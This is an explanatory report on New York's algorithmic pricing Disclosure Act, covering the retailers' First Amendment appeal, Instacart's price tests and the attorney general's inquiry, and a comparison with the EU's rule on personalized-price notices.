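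The more lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The ad was true, but losing clients might still owe court costs, and many people don't know the difference. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers to mention the costs. It reasoned that the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because the information is valuable to consumers, so a seller has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts. Under the *Zauderer* test, a state may require sellers to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they offer. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate interest, and it must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

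| | Zauderer test | Intermediate scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| State's interest | Legitimate, such as informing shoppers | Substantial |
| Link between the law and that interest | Reasonable | Direct |
| Support for the law | No data required under Second Circuit precedent | Studies, experience or common sense |
| Limit on the law's reach | Not unduly burdensome | No more extensive than necessary |

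The choice of test nearly decides the case because New York did so little to explain the Act. The federation alleges that the legislature held no substantive hearings and made no findings that personalized prices harm anyone. Under the Zauderer test, the budget memorandum's single sentence about consumer awareness is nearly enough. The Second Circuit does not require a state to support a commercial disclosure rule with data, and in one unpublished decision it required the challenger to disprove every conceivable justification. Under intermediate scrutiny, a court would ask what harm the notice prevents and why New York could not have limited it to price increases or sensitive data. Answering those questions requires evidence, so the federation would have had a much better chance of avoiding dismissal.

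Each side claims that it would win under either test. The Supreme Court made the Zauderer test look less lenient in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as *NIFLA*, which concerned notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centers. These centers try to dissuade women from abortion. The court ruled that a state must show that a compelled notice addresses a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical". *Volokh v. James* (2025) concerned a New York law requiring social networks to publish their content moderation policies. The Second Circuit declined to settle how strict the Zauderer test is and confirmed only that it is more relaxed than ordinary intermediate scrutiny.

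### Is the notice misleading?

The National Retail Federation accepts that the notice is literally true but objects to what shoppers will infer from it. "Set by an algorithm" could suggest that software calculated the most they would pay. "Personal data" could make them think of Social Security numbers or medical records when the retailer knows only what they have bought from it.

The federation's main precedent is *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California required a warning that the weedkiller glyphosate is known to cause cancer. One group of experts had classified it as "probably carcinogenic", which was enough to make it a "known" carcinogen under the state's statute, although the weight of the evidence suggested otherwise. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the warning was not purely factual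 because shoppers unfamiliar with the statute would take "known" in its ordinary sense and be misled about the science.

Rakoff thought this case differed from the one over the glyphosate warning, which misled people because one word's legal meaning differed from its everyday meaning. The federation was objecting to the overall impression the notice gave, and had not alleged that "algorithm" or "personal data" meant something different in the Act than in ordinary speech. He called the federation's predictions about shoppers "entirely speculative". He added that the Second Circuit has never excluded true but misleading statements from the Zauderer test, and he assumed only for the sake of argument that such an exclusion might exist.

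On appeal, the federation tries to supply the missing allegation with dictionary definitions. It cites the Oxford English Dictionary, where "personal data" now refers especially to confidential information, such as details of someone's finances or medical history, and the Cambridge Dictionary, which defines it as information that a person doesn't want everyone to know. The New York Attorney General replies with Black's Law Dictionary, whose definition is close to the Act's: data linked or traceable to a specific individual. EPIC cites a guide from a federal standards agency, where the term covers any information about an individual.

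Legal dictionaries and technical guides are weak evidence of how shoppers understand a phrase, so the comparison with *Wheat Growers* is closer than it was in Rakoff's court. But the glyphosate warning was false if a reader took "known" in its everyday sense, whereas a shopper who learns that a store used a record of her purchases could reasonably call that record personal data, even if the phrase would first have made her think of something more sensitive.

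The attorney general also doubts that anyone would think a retailer had used medical records to price a backpack. She thinks retailers can clear up any remaining confusion themselves, and EPIC suggests they link to the relevant part of their privacy policy. EPIC considers the required wording neutral, unlike a sentence such as "We surveilled you to raise your prices".

The risk that shoppers will assume they are paying more is harder to dismiss, because the notice is worded the same for a discount as for a surcharge. The federation points out that in *Zauderer* the Supreme Court found a literally true advertisement misleading without asking for a survey, because the risk of confusion was self-evident. It argues that its account of how shoppers will misread the notice is at least plausible. Experiments with similar notices, covered in a later section, provide some evidence on whether that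 account is right.

### Is it controversial?

In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* test to a notice that told patients at licensed pregnancy centers how to obtain state-funded services, including abortion. It refused because the notice concerned services the centers did not provide and because abortion was "anything but" an uncontroversial topic. The National Retail Federation argues that New York's notice likewise forces retailers into a public debate, on the side of people who think algorithmic pricing is harmful. It compares the notice to a hypothetical law requiring farmers to label produce as "not harvested by American labor". The label could be true, but farmers would have to take part in an argument about immigration.

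Rakoff replied that a disclosure doesn't become controversial just because it relates to a controversial practice. A retailer either used personal data to set the price or didn't, and it remains free to tell customers that the practice is good for them. He drew on two Second Circuit decisions from 2025. In *CompassCare v. Hochul*, the court upheld a requirement that employee handbooks describe workers' legal protections for their reproductive health decisions, and Rakoff added that pricing algorithms are hardly more controversial than abortion. In *Volokh*, the court reasoned that the fact that a social network has moderation policies is not controversial, even though the policies themselves may be.

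The New York Attorney General points out that restaurants made a similar objection when New York City required chains to post calorie counts. The restaurants did not want to tell diners that calories were especially important, and the Second Circuit rejected their challenge in 2009. EPIC argues that controversy over a practice strengthens the case for disclosing it, because shoppers who object can then avoid it and voters can decide whether they want it regulated.

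The farm label is a problem for Rakoff's reasoning. If every true statement about the seller's own business is uncontroversial, then so is that label. The state could answer more narrowly that its notice concerns the price, which matters to every buyer, while the nationality of farm workers does not change what the shopper pays or gets.

The retailers' federation mentions strict scrutiny only to preserve the argument for later review, and it concedes that the Second Circuit has never applied that standard to a commercial disclosure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce goes further and calls for strict scrutiny, arguing that New York is forcing companies to express the state's viewpoint. It quotes a memo in which a Senate sponsor described algorithmic pricing as "deceptive and unfair". The memo accompanied a separate Senate bill, not the budget bill that became law, though the state told Rakoff that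 the Senate bill's history was instructive.

### Preventing deception and satisfying curiosity

The National Retail Federation argues that the lenient *Zauderer* test applies only when a notice corrects misleading advertising, because the Supreme Court referred in that case to the state's interest in "preventing deception of consumers". The federation says a store that shows a personalized price has misled nobody. It also cites *Milavetz* (2010), in which the Court applied the test to debt-relief firms' advertisements that the Court considered inherently misleading.

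Second Circuit precedent is against the federation here. In 2001 the court applied the Zauderer test to labels on light bulbs containing mercury, which were meant to inform buyers, not to correct a deception. It later applied the test to the calorie counts. The federation objects that both decisions came before *Milavetz*, but *Volokh* came after it, and in that case the court treated withholding information material to consumers as equivalent to misleading them. The New York Attorney General lists five other federal appeals courts that do not limit the test to deception. A panel of the Second Circuit normally has to follow the court's earlier decisions, so the federation's argument may have a better chance at the Supreme Court.

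Rakoff also found that the notice prevents a kind of deception. Without it, a shopper may assume that everyone sees the same price. EPIC cites a 2025 Consumer Reports survey to show that people generally expect to pay the same as others in their area.

The retailers have a stronger argument in *International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy* (1996), in which the Second Circuit ruled against a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. The court held that "consumer curiosity alone" could not justify compelling even an accurate statement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that New York has offered no other reason. Vermont required the mercury labels to protect people and the environment from poisoning, and New York City required the calorie counts to reduce obesity, but transparency is the Disclosure Act's only goal. The Washington Legal Foundation likewise wants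 the state to prove a serious harm such as mercury poisoning, cancer or fraud. It argues there is "no public harm when markets clear", meaning when willing sellers find willing buyers.

The Chamber also contends that the Zauderer test covers only the terms of a sale. It argues that the price is one of those terms, but that how the seller arrived at the price is an internal decision, much like a farmer's decision to use the hormone. Rakoff addressed this argument in one sentence, writing that algorithmic pricing was "undoubtedly part and parcel" of the terms.

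The comparison with milk doesn't quite work because personalized pricing can change the amount a shopper pays, whereas the court in *Amestoy* proceeded on the basis that the hormone made no detectable difference to the milk. The attorney general says shoppers who see the notice can compare their price with someone else's, disable tracking cookies or change their digital profiles. EPIC adds that they may look for the product at other stores, which are more likely to offer them a different price when pricing is personalized. These uses of the notice go beyond curiosity, at least if shoppers act on it.

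The federation also argues that New York is addressing a hypothetical problem. It points out that the FTC staff report behind the Senate bill contained only initial findings about pricing tools. Rakoff found it enough that the tools exist and that the federation's own members use personal data to offer different prices. Those facts show that there is something to disclose, though not that anyone is worse off for not knowing it. Under the Zauderer test, the state may not need to prove that anyone is.

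### The exemptions

The National Retail Federation argues that the Act's exemptions discriminate between speakers and should trigger at least intermediate scrutiny. It cites *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using doctors' prescription data for marketing but let others use the data for other purposes.

Rakoff answered that *Sorrell* was about restricting speech. He reasoned that silencing some speakers can distort a debate, while requiring facts from only some sellers adds information and leaves everyone free to talk. He knew of no case applying *Sorrell* to an ordinary commercial disclosure. He left open whether exemptions could ever burden one viewpoint so heavily that a disclosure law would need closer review, because the federation had not alleged such an effect. The federation replies that the Second Circuit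 wrote in *Volokh* that courts should treat compelled speech like other content-based regulation.

The exemptions also raise doubts about whether the Act serves its purpose. The federation argues that if New York were worried about sensitive data, it would not exempt banks and insurers while regulating family businesses that sell bug spray. EPIC responds that nobody expects an insurer to charge all customers the same rate, and that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires disclosures about the use of consumer reports. Existing subscribers can compare a lower offer with the price they already pay.

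The New York Attorney General cites two cases in which the Second Circuit accepted partial rules. The calorie requirement covered about 10 percent of New York City's restaurants, and a city ban on advertising in for-hire vehicles had an exception for Taxi TV. The second case is especially useful to the state because the court upheld the ban under intermediate scrutiny. These precedents make the Act's exemptions a weak reason to strike it down, even if some exemptions are hard to justify. For example, EPIC's point about insurance rates doesn't justify exempting other products that a company subject to the insurance law may sell.

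### The burden of eleven words

The National Retail Federation describes product-page space as valuable real estate and says the notice would take some of it from retailers' own messages. Rakoff found this implausible for a single sentence in any readable format, especially online, where space is less limited than in print. In 2024, a federal appeals court had upheld cigarette warnings that left manufacturers half the package surface. In *NIFLA*, by contrast, the Supreme Court objected to a notice requirement so demanding that it could drown out the speaker's own message.

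The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects more to the notice's timing than to its length. Retailers must show a message that the Chamber calls "ominous" just as they are asking for a sale, and it predicts that many will stop offering personalized discounts. Shoppers who would have received those discounts would then pay more. This objection is more serious than the one about space, but its strength depends on why customers leave. The notice has misled them if they leave because they wrongly think the price is higher, but customers who understand it and leave because they dislike the practice are making the informed choice that New York wanted.

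The federation argues that New York could have avoided the problem by requiring the notice only when a seller uses sensitive data or raises a price. As the federation complains, Rakoff did not address discounts when he considered the burden, though he had discussed them earlier in his opinion. The New York Attorney General argues for including discounts because, without an agreed regular price, nobody can tell which customers got a discount and which paid extra. Researchers found, for example, that Instacart was charging five different prices for the same dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79.

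EPIC makes a related argument about advertised discounts. A customer who gets 10 percent off may think she got a good deal, but she is paying more than most others if they get 25 percent off. A rule limited to price increases would let a retailer avoid the notice by setting a high list price and giving almost everyone a discount from it. This reasoning is convincing for sellers with no stable regular price but less so for a store that charges most people $20 for a shirt and sends a few customers a $2 coupon. The Act treats both kinds of seller alike.

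### Dismissal without evidence

When a defendant moves to dismiss, the judge must accept the complaint's plausible factual claims as true and decide whether those facts would amount to a violation. The National Retail Federation contends that Rakoff instead resolved factual disputes, including how shoppers would read the notice and how much space it would take. It relies on *Cornelio v. Connecticut* (2022), in which the Second Circuit wrote that dismissing a First Amendment challenge at this stage is "rarely, if ever" appropriate. The Chamber and the Washington Legal Foundation add that he reversed the burden of proof by expecting retailers to show why the state couldn't compel their speech.

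The New York Attorney General replies that which First Amendment test applies is a question of law when both sides agree on what the statute requires, as they do here. The Second Circuit has upheld dismissals of disclosure-rule challenges under the Zauderer test, including one in 2010. In *Volokh*, by contrast, the parties disagreed about what New York's social media law required, so the Second Circuit asked the state's highest court to interpret it before going further.

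The federation wants at least a chance to amend its complaint, and it proposes to survey consumers about how they understand the notice. The attorney general objects that the federation never asked Rakoff for permission to amend and has not done any surveys. She also argues that a few confused shoppers would not change the legal analysis.

However, if a good survey found that most people who saw the notice beside a discount thought they were paying extra, Rakoff's description of the retailers' claims as speculative would no longer hold. The survey would matter legally only if the Second Circuit recognizes an exclusion for statements that are true but misleading. In that case, the federation has a reasonable argument that Rakoff should have allowed it to gather evidence. Otherwise, the judges have little reason to send the case back.

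### The state's fallback and the pending appeal

The New York Attorney General argues that the Act would also survive intermediate scrutiny, if the Second Circuit chooses that standard. She writes that the Supreme Court has allowed states to justify laws under this standard with studies, anecdotes and common sense, and that the Second Circuit requires only a reasonable fit between the law and its goal. She cites a study that found Amazon, Staples and the video game store Steam varied prices by as much as 166 percent according to customers' locations. She also cites research on Instacart, where prices differed for almost three quarters of the grocery items tested.

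These examples would probably be easier to challenge under the stricter test. The Instacart tests did not link the price differences to personal data, and the results came out in December 2025, seven months after Hochul signed the Act. The National Retail Federation says the state must defend the Act with the reasons it had when it passed the law, not reasons it found during the lawsuit. It also argues that New York already has laws against discrimination, price gouging and unfair business practices. But those laws don't require sellers to tell shoppers that a lawful price was personalized, so they can't replace the notice if informing shoppers is itself a substantial interest.

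The Second Circuit appeal appears still undecided. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) case page listed it as pending in mid-August 2026, and no ruling is known as of early December. The court could uphold the dismissal, allow the federation to amend its complaint or send the case back for evidence.

In August 2026 the same court ruled against a New York City law that required food-delivery apps to share customers' data with restaurants. The Disclosure Act instead requires a seller to show shoppers a one-sentence notice about its own price, so the ruling does not settle which test applies to that notice.

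Even if the federation wins its appeal, retailers may have to keep showing the notice for some time. The federation did not appeal the denial of its preliminary injunction, so if the Second Circuit only revives the lawsuit, the Act will remain in force unless a court blocks it or the attorney general again agrees to delay enforcement.

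## Instacart's price tests and the attorney general's inquiry

Attorney General Letitia James made her first known use of the Disclosure Act on January 8, 2026, when her office wrote to the grocery delivery company Instacart. A month earlier, researchers had shown that Instacart was quoting shoppers different prices for the same item from the same store at the same time. Instacart said its software had assigned those prices at random. The Act may still have required its notice beside them, because a random test often relies on an account number or device to keep each shopper's prices consistent.

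### The shopping tests

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) describes five tests that the economic think tank ran in September 2025 with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organization. Each test covered one store. Three of the stores were Safeway supermarkets, one in Seattle and two in Washington, D.C., and the other two were Target stores in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio.

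In four of the tests, volunteers joined a video call and researchers helped them fill their Instacart carts with the same 18 to 20 items. Everyone shopped at once, took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. For the fifth test, volunteers did the same in a conference room about a mile from one of the Washington Safeways. The researchers had shoppers choose store pickup or, for Target, enter the store's address, so that delivery distance could not affect the prices. The researchers did not record taxes or service fees.

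Of the 437 people who sent in prices, 193 supplied screenshots that the researchers could use, 14 of them from the conference room. Many of the others had missed an item, picked the wrong package size or opened the wrong store.

Shoppers saw more than one price for 74 percent of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. At the Seattle Safeway, 8 percent of shoppers saw a box of Wheat Thins crackers for $3.99, another 8 percent saw $4.31, 22 percent saw $4.69 and 62 percent saw $4.89.

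The gaps between whole carts were smaller, because a shopper with a high price for one item might have a low price for another.

| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
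| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

The researchers put the average gap at about 7 percent, though the totals they published give an average closer to 6 percent. The share of shoppers who saw low totals also varied. In Seattle, 8 percent saw the lowest total, while in North Canton nearly 63 percent saw one of the two lowest, which were 38 cents apart.

Sometimes only the advertised discount differed. Every shopper at one Washington Safeway saw the same bottle of Heinz ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and as much as $5.59 for others. The Disclosure Act probably doesn't cover this practice, since everyone would have paid the same. Groundwork Collaborative suggests the practice may conflict with FTC guidance on fictitious former prices.

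### What the tests can show

The study is strong evidence that Instacart was deliberately showing different people different prices, which the company doesn't dispute. Everyone shopped at the same time, so changes in stock or demand over the day can't explain the differences. The shopper's location can't fully explain them either, because the results from the conference room were similar to those from the video calls.

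The study can't show why a particular shopper got a particular price. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart, and found only small differences that could easily have been chance. Random assignment would produce that result, but so might pricing based on personal data the survey didn't cover, such as past orders. The sample was also small once divided among five stores, and the researchers didn't ask about shopping history in the Safeway tests.

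The software almost certainly assigned prices for many items together. At the Saint Paul Target, 97 percent of shoppers fell into seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. If 15 of the items had two prices each and the software had drawn each price separately for each shopper, there would have been more than 32,000 possible combinations of prices, and two shoppers would rarely have matched. Something must therefore have tied each shopper to a set of prices, and it could have been an account, a device or a single visit to the site.

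In a smaller check in November 2025, the researchers had 88 volunteers look up two products at 15 retailers. They found signs of similar tests at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts Farmers Market, but left these results out of their main figures.

The study's estimate that a household could lose about $1,200 a year is much weaker than its price comparisons. The researchers took 7 percent of $17,424, Instacart's estimate of what a household of four adults spends on groceries in a year. The result is how much more a household would pay if it always got the highest total instead of the lowest. If the software reassigns shoppers at random for each test, a household will get high prices in some weeks and low ones in others, and its extra cost over a year will be far smaller. Instacart correctly objected that the researchers had projected short tests of one unusual basket over a whole year.

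None of the five stores was in New York, and the September tests took place before the Act was in force. The study therefore could not establish a violation, though it could give the attorney general a reason to ask questions.

### Instacart's explanation

About a week after the study came out, Instacart published a reply, *The Truth About Pricing Tests on Instacart*. It described the tests as A/B tests, in which a seller shows one price to some randomly chosen customers and a different price to others, then compares sales. Some customers saw prices slightly higher than before the test, and others saw prices slightly lower. If a lower price sells a lot more cereal but hardly any more frozen vegetables, a grocer knows to discount the cereal for everyone.

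Instacart said it assigned customers to groups at random by product category and store location. It denied using personal, demographic or individual behavioral information to set item prices online, and said it didn't let its retail partners do so.

The technology came from Eversight, a pricing software company that Instacart bought in 2022. Instacart began offering item price tests to retailers in 2023, Carroll reported for Quartz. In marketing that Groundwork Collaborative quotes, Instacart promised grocers 1 to 3 percent more sales and 2 to 5 percent more profit on each additional sale. Instacart also assured them that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment" and that the price changes were negligible for any one person.

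Two members of the research project doubt that the tests were as impersonal as Instacart claims. In *Same Cart, Different Price*, a presentation to a United Nations working group, Gardner and Gedye (2026) pointed out that Eversight's patents mention purchase history, age, gender, household size and income. Instacart answered that patents use broad language to keep options open. That reply has some merit, because a patent describes what an invention could do and gives little evidence of how a company ran a given test.

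Gardner and Gedye also challenge Instacart's statement that most customers saw the standard price, saying that 92 percent of shoppers had a total above the lowest one. But that figure comes from the Seattle store alone, and the standard price may not be the lowest. If Wheat Thins normally cost $4.89 at that store, most shoppers saw the standard price and the rest saw a discount.

Their criticism of Instacart's claim that retailers control prices on its platform is better founded, because Instacart chose the prices of Target's products itself. Instacart told the researchers that only 10 retail partners ran tests, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added an amount to cover its own costs and had been testing how much to add.

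On December 22, 2025, Instacart announced in *Ending Item Price Tests on Instacart* that it was stopping all item price tests immediately and that retailers could no longer use Eversight to run them. It promised that two families shopping for the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. Grocers could still charge different prices at different stores.

The promise covers only item prices. Instacart said it would keep offering promotions and discounts, and its partners may still test these on customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart had already told the researchers that food brands advertising on its platform may use behavioral data to decide which discounts or promotions to offer. Those offers are closer to what the Disclosure Act describes than the random tests were.

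### The letter of January 8

When the attorney general's office wrote to Instacart, the company was already displaying a version of the notice on some of its store pages. Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters that, along with the required sentence, Instacart told shoppers that some prices or fees might vary because of randomized tests, that it used information such as a delivery address to calculate fees, and that it offered "certain personalized incentives".

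Assistant Attorney General Ryan Galisewski wrote that Instacart's disclosure did not appear to be "clear and conspicuous" because it was on a separate page, linked from some retailers' front pages, according to MediaPost's *New York AG Questions Instacart Over Pricing*. The link was in fine print. The notice was missing from category and product pages, where shoppers see prices, according to Subscription Insider's *NY AG Demands Instacart Document "Price Experiments"* (2026).

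Galisewski gave Instacart until January 29 to supply:

- its agreements with eight retailers (Target, Stop & Shop, Wegmans, Best Buy, Key Food, Aldi, ShopRite and Costco) and six food and drink brands (Frito-Lay, Hormel, Nabisco, Oscar Mayer, Pepsi and Coca-Cola), with earlier versions if the terms had changed around the December 22 announcement;
- information about Eversight and about Caper Carts, Instacart's shopping carts with screens that can show targeted offers in a store, including whether personal data affected any price;
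- a description of every price experiment, with its dates, how the software chose and assigned customers, what it varied, whether it used customer data and how much the totals changed;
- screenshots of prices, discounts and disclosures on the website and in the app, from the first price a shopper sees through to the purchase.

Instacart replied the same day that it believed it was "in full compliance" with the Act. It repeated that it had never used personal, demographic or behavioral data to set item prices.

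Even if that is true, Instacart may have put the notice in the wrong place. Its explanation mentioned personalized incentives and delivery fees based on addresses. If those amounts need the notice, it has to appear next to them, not on a page behind a link. A shopper who did find the page would read that an algorithm had set "this price" but couldn't tell which price it meant. Instacart could argue that the Act doesn't cover its fees or offers and that it posted the notice only as a precaution. That would be a better defense than saying the notice was close enough to those amounts.

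The agreements might also show who was responsible for the notice. The Act applies to a business that both sets a personalized price and presents it to the shopper. When a supermarket sets the price and Instacart displays it, each could argue that it did only one of the two. Instacart couldn't make that argument about Target's products, because it did both.

The item tests may have overlapped with the Act for about six weeks, from November 10 to December 22. The attorney general would have to show that Instacart ran them on New York shoppers during that time, which is one reason to ask for the dates. She would also have to show that the tests used personal data.

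### When a price test uses personal data

The act requires a notice when an algorithm sets a fluctuating price using data that could reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or device. In its letter to Instacart, the attorney general's office said an algorithm meets this definition when it uses a consumer's behavior and other personal data to inform the price at checkout, according to *Your Data, Your Price* by the law firm Proskauer. That statement covers a price based on someone's shopping habits, but it gives less guidance on random price tests, and no court is known to have ruled on one.

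Suppose a grocery site tests two prices for a tub of yogurt, $4 and $5. Its software picks one at random each time anyone opens the page and keeps no record of who saw which price. An algorithm has set the price, but it has used no data about the shopper, so the site doesn't need the notice. It is also doubtful that a randomly chosen price "fluctuates dependent on conditions", which the Act requires for the notice to apply.

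Few stores would run a test this way, because the yogurt could cost $4 on the product page and $5 in the cart. A store can avoid this without personal data by picking one price at random each day for all shoppers. But if it wants to show two prices on the same day, it needs a way to remember which one each shopper got.

**A price tied to an account number.** The site could show $4 to customers with even account numbers and $5 to those with odd ones. If it assigned the numbers in order of registration, the two groups should be much alike, so the test would work as well as a random one. But the software now uses a number that identifies a particular customer to choose her price. Under the Act's wording, that number is personal data, and both groups should see the notice.

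The site's operator would argue that an odd account number reveals nothing about a customer. That argument is sensible given the law's purpose, but the law's definition of personal data doesn't require the data to reveal a habit or characteristic.

The site has a better argument against requiring the notice if it first chooses the price at random, saves it under the customer's account and looks it up on later visits. A court could conclude that the algorithm that set the price used no personal data, since the account number only helps the software find a price already chosen. It could also treat the random choice and the lookup as one process, because the software needs the account number to determine which price to show. The text slightly favors requiring the notice here too, but this is the closest of the cases.

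Subscription Insider warns that calling a price test "just an experiment" may not protect a company, because most testing systems use identifiers that can be linked to a person or device. Proskauer takes a similar view of experiments that use identifiable personal data, and mentions larger groups or loyalty tiers as a way to reduce the risk.

Requiring the notice for such a test would also strengthen the retailers' complaint that the wording misleads people. The store would only have checked whether a customer's account number was odd or even, but she would probably think it had drawn some conclusion about her if she read that an algorithm had used her personal data.

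Instacart has said that it assigned customers at random, but it hasn't publicly explained how it kept each customer's prices the same from page to page. When it denied using personal data, it may have meant only that it ignored customers' characteristics and behavior. If the software used account numbers, the denial could be true in the ordinary sense but wrong under the Act. For the item tests, the most important question in the attorney general's letter is therefore how the software assigned customers.

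Suppose one customer buys the yogurt every week and another has stopped buying it. The software uses their purchase histories to charge the first $5 and offer the second a $1 coupon. Because each customer's history affected her price, the site must show both of them the notice. This case fits the attorney general's description of prices informed by behavior.

If brands on Instacart use past purchases to choose who gets a discount on a particular product, the discounted price still needs the notice now that the item tests have ended. Whether an offer of $10 off any order over $50 needs it is less certain, because the Act refers to the price of a specific product or service and that discount applies to the whole cart.

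### How other apps have used the notice

Delivery and ride-hailing apps began showing the notice within days of the Act taking effect. A November 14, 2025, post on Ridesharing Forum, which is not a strong source for the exact wording, describes a message that appears to come from DoorDash. The message said that the company used customers' delivery addresses to calculate distance and fees, and their "past orders and favorite stores" to choose personalized promotions. It then gave the sentence the Act requires. According to the same post, some Uber customers in New York saw that sentence on the screen before checkout, without any details about the law.

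Uber said it was not personalizing prices in the usual sense. Its spokesman called the law "poorly drafted and ambiguous" and said the company considered only geographic factors and demand, according to Slashdot's *New York Now Requires Retailers To Tell You*, which summarizes a November 2025 New York Times article.

Uber may need to display the notice even if it is telling the truth, because the Act may cover both local surge fares and delivery fees based on a customer's address. A company that isn't sure whether the Act applies has good reason to display the notice anyway.

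The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog doubted Uber's denial. In a video, it asked why Uber quoted two people fares more than a dollar apart for the same ride if only geography and demand mattered. The group suggested that Uber might have known about a flight or a low phone battery, but acknowledged that it could "only speculate".

Tech Policy Press' *How to Test New York's Algorithmic Pricing Law* mentions reports of the notice at DoorDash, Uber and Uber Eats, and proposes that researchers use the notice to decide where to look for personalized prices. Groundwork Collaborative also saw this use for the notice but doubted that it would help shoppers much. The early examples suggest that such a search will turn up many false leads. A fee for a longer delivery and a discount based on someone's past orders carry the same eleven-word notice, and people can tell them apart only if the company adds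 an explanation, as DoorDash did.

### Since the letter

The January 29 deadline passed without any public account of what Instacart handed over. The attorney general has not announced a finding, and Instacart's obligations under the Act remain in dispute.

Her letter was probably not the cease-and-desist letter that the Act requires before a lawsuit. According to published accounts, it expressed concerns and set a deadline for providing documents, not for correcting violations. If that is right, the attorney general would have to send a second letter before seeking penalties, and Instacart could still avoid them by correcting its notices in time.

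James has meanwhile called for stricter rules. On March 16, 2026, she appeared at a rally for two bills that would, among other things, ban personalized pricing in New York, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Algorithmic and Surveillance-Based Pricing in State AGs' Crosshairs* (2026).

Congress also took up the Instacart study. The House Oversight Committee's *Letter to Instacart* (2026), signed by its chairman, James Comer, on March 5, asked the company for documents by March 19 on its pricing algorithms, experiments and sources of consumer data. Comer also raised the possibility that a pricing tool used by at least ten retailers could help them coordinate prices, which would be algorithmic price-fixing, a practice the Disclosure Act doesn't address. The committee is not known to have published any findings. Instacart is also one of the nine companies in the FTC's current study.

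In October 2026 DoorDash agreed to buy Instacart for about $17 billion, subject to shareholder and regulatory approval. The Instacart brand and app would remain, according to *Mamdani warns DoorDash-Instacart deal could raise prices* (Castro, 2026). New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, objected that consolidation would raise prices. Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up* reports that antitrust observers expect close scrutiny of the deal, partly because the FTC was opening its pricing study at the same time.

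As of early December 2026, the attorney general is not known to have filed a lawsuit, reached a settlement or obtained a penalty under the Disclosure Act. The $60 million in customer refunds that Instacart agreed to in December 2025 settled a separate FTC case about its delivery advertising and subscription sign-ups. In a March 2026 review of the Act, Duane Morris cited only the Instacart letter as a possible enforcement action. Published accounts of the Act's enforcement mention no private lawsuits, and the Act gives shoppers no right to bring one.

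## The European notice rule and experiments with shoppers

New York's notice can help shoppers only if they see it and act on it. Online sellers in the European Union (EU) have had to give a similar notice since May 28, 2022, more than three years before the Disclosure Act took effect. In the most direct test of such notices on shoppers, most people didn't remember seeing the notice, and it had no measurable effect on what they bought.

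### What European sellers must tell shoppers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/2161* (2019) added an item to the Consumer Rights Directive's list of facts that sellers must give shoppers before an online purchase. The seller must state, "where applicable, that the price was personalised on the basis of automated decision-making". A directive binds governments, so each EU country had to write this duty into its own law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidance in December 2021.

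The preamble explains that sellers can use profiling to assess a shopper's purchasing power, and that people who know this can take the risks into account. Tjon Akon points out in *The Calculus of Data Disclosure and Price Acceptance* that the preamble doesn't explain how to assess those risks. The preamble also excludes dynamic pricing without personalization. A hotel that raises every guest's rate because few rooms are left therefore doesn't have to give notice in Paris or New York.

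The EU does not prescribe the wording of the notice. Sellers must disclose personalized pricing in a "clear and comprehensible manner", according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. They don't have to disclose which data or criteria they used, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. A shoe store could probably comply with "We personalized this price automatically." Shoppers would not learn from that sentence, or from New York's notice, whether personalization had raised or lowered the price.

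The biggest practical difference is timing. European law requires the notice only just before the shopper enters into a contract, so a store could wait until the checkout page, after she has chosen a size and typed in her address. New York requires the notice to accompany the price from the first search result onward.

The EU also has a rule for sales that leave little space or time for information, such as those by text message or voice assistant. The seller must give the total price and a few other essentials through the same channel, but can provide the rest, including the fact that the price is personalized, in another appropriate way. The Disclosure Act has no equivalent, so it is hard to apply to a price spoken aloud.

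The European duty covers distance sales and sales made away from the seller's premises, such as on a doorstep. It doesn't cover ordinary sales in a shop, so a supermarket that showed personalized prices on a shopping cart's screen would need a notice in New York but not in Germany. It also excludes passenger transport. Five of the nine companies in the FTC's current study are airlines or ride-hailing companies, and most of their fares would probably fall outside the European rule.

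A random price test that sorts customers by account number is one of the hardest cases under the Disclosure Act, but probably an easier one in Europe. The directive doesn't define "personalised", and the seller can argue that the price isn't personalised because it has not profiled anyone or tailored the price to them.

Each country sets its own penalties. The directive requires a minimum level only for coordinated action against violations that affect several countries. In those cases, the maximum fine must be at least 4 percent of the seller's annual turnover in the countries concerned, which is €20 million for a retailer that sells €500 million a year there. If turnover figures are unavailable, the maximum must be at least €2 million.

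European shoppers may also have their own claims. The directive entitles people harmed by an unfair commercial practice to remedies such as compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract, but shoppers would have to show that leaving out the notice was such a practice.

| | European rule | Disclosure Act |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Seller's choice | Fixed sentence |
| Timing | Before the purchase | Every time the seller shows the price |
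| Ordinary sales in a shop | Not covered | Covered |
| Passenger fares | Not covered | Covered, with an exception for some location data |
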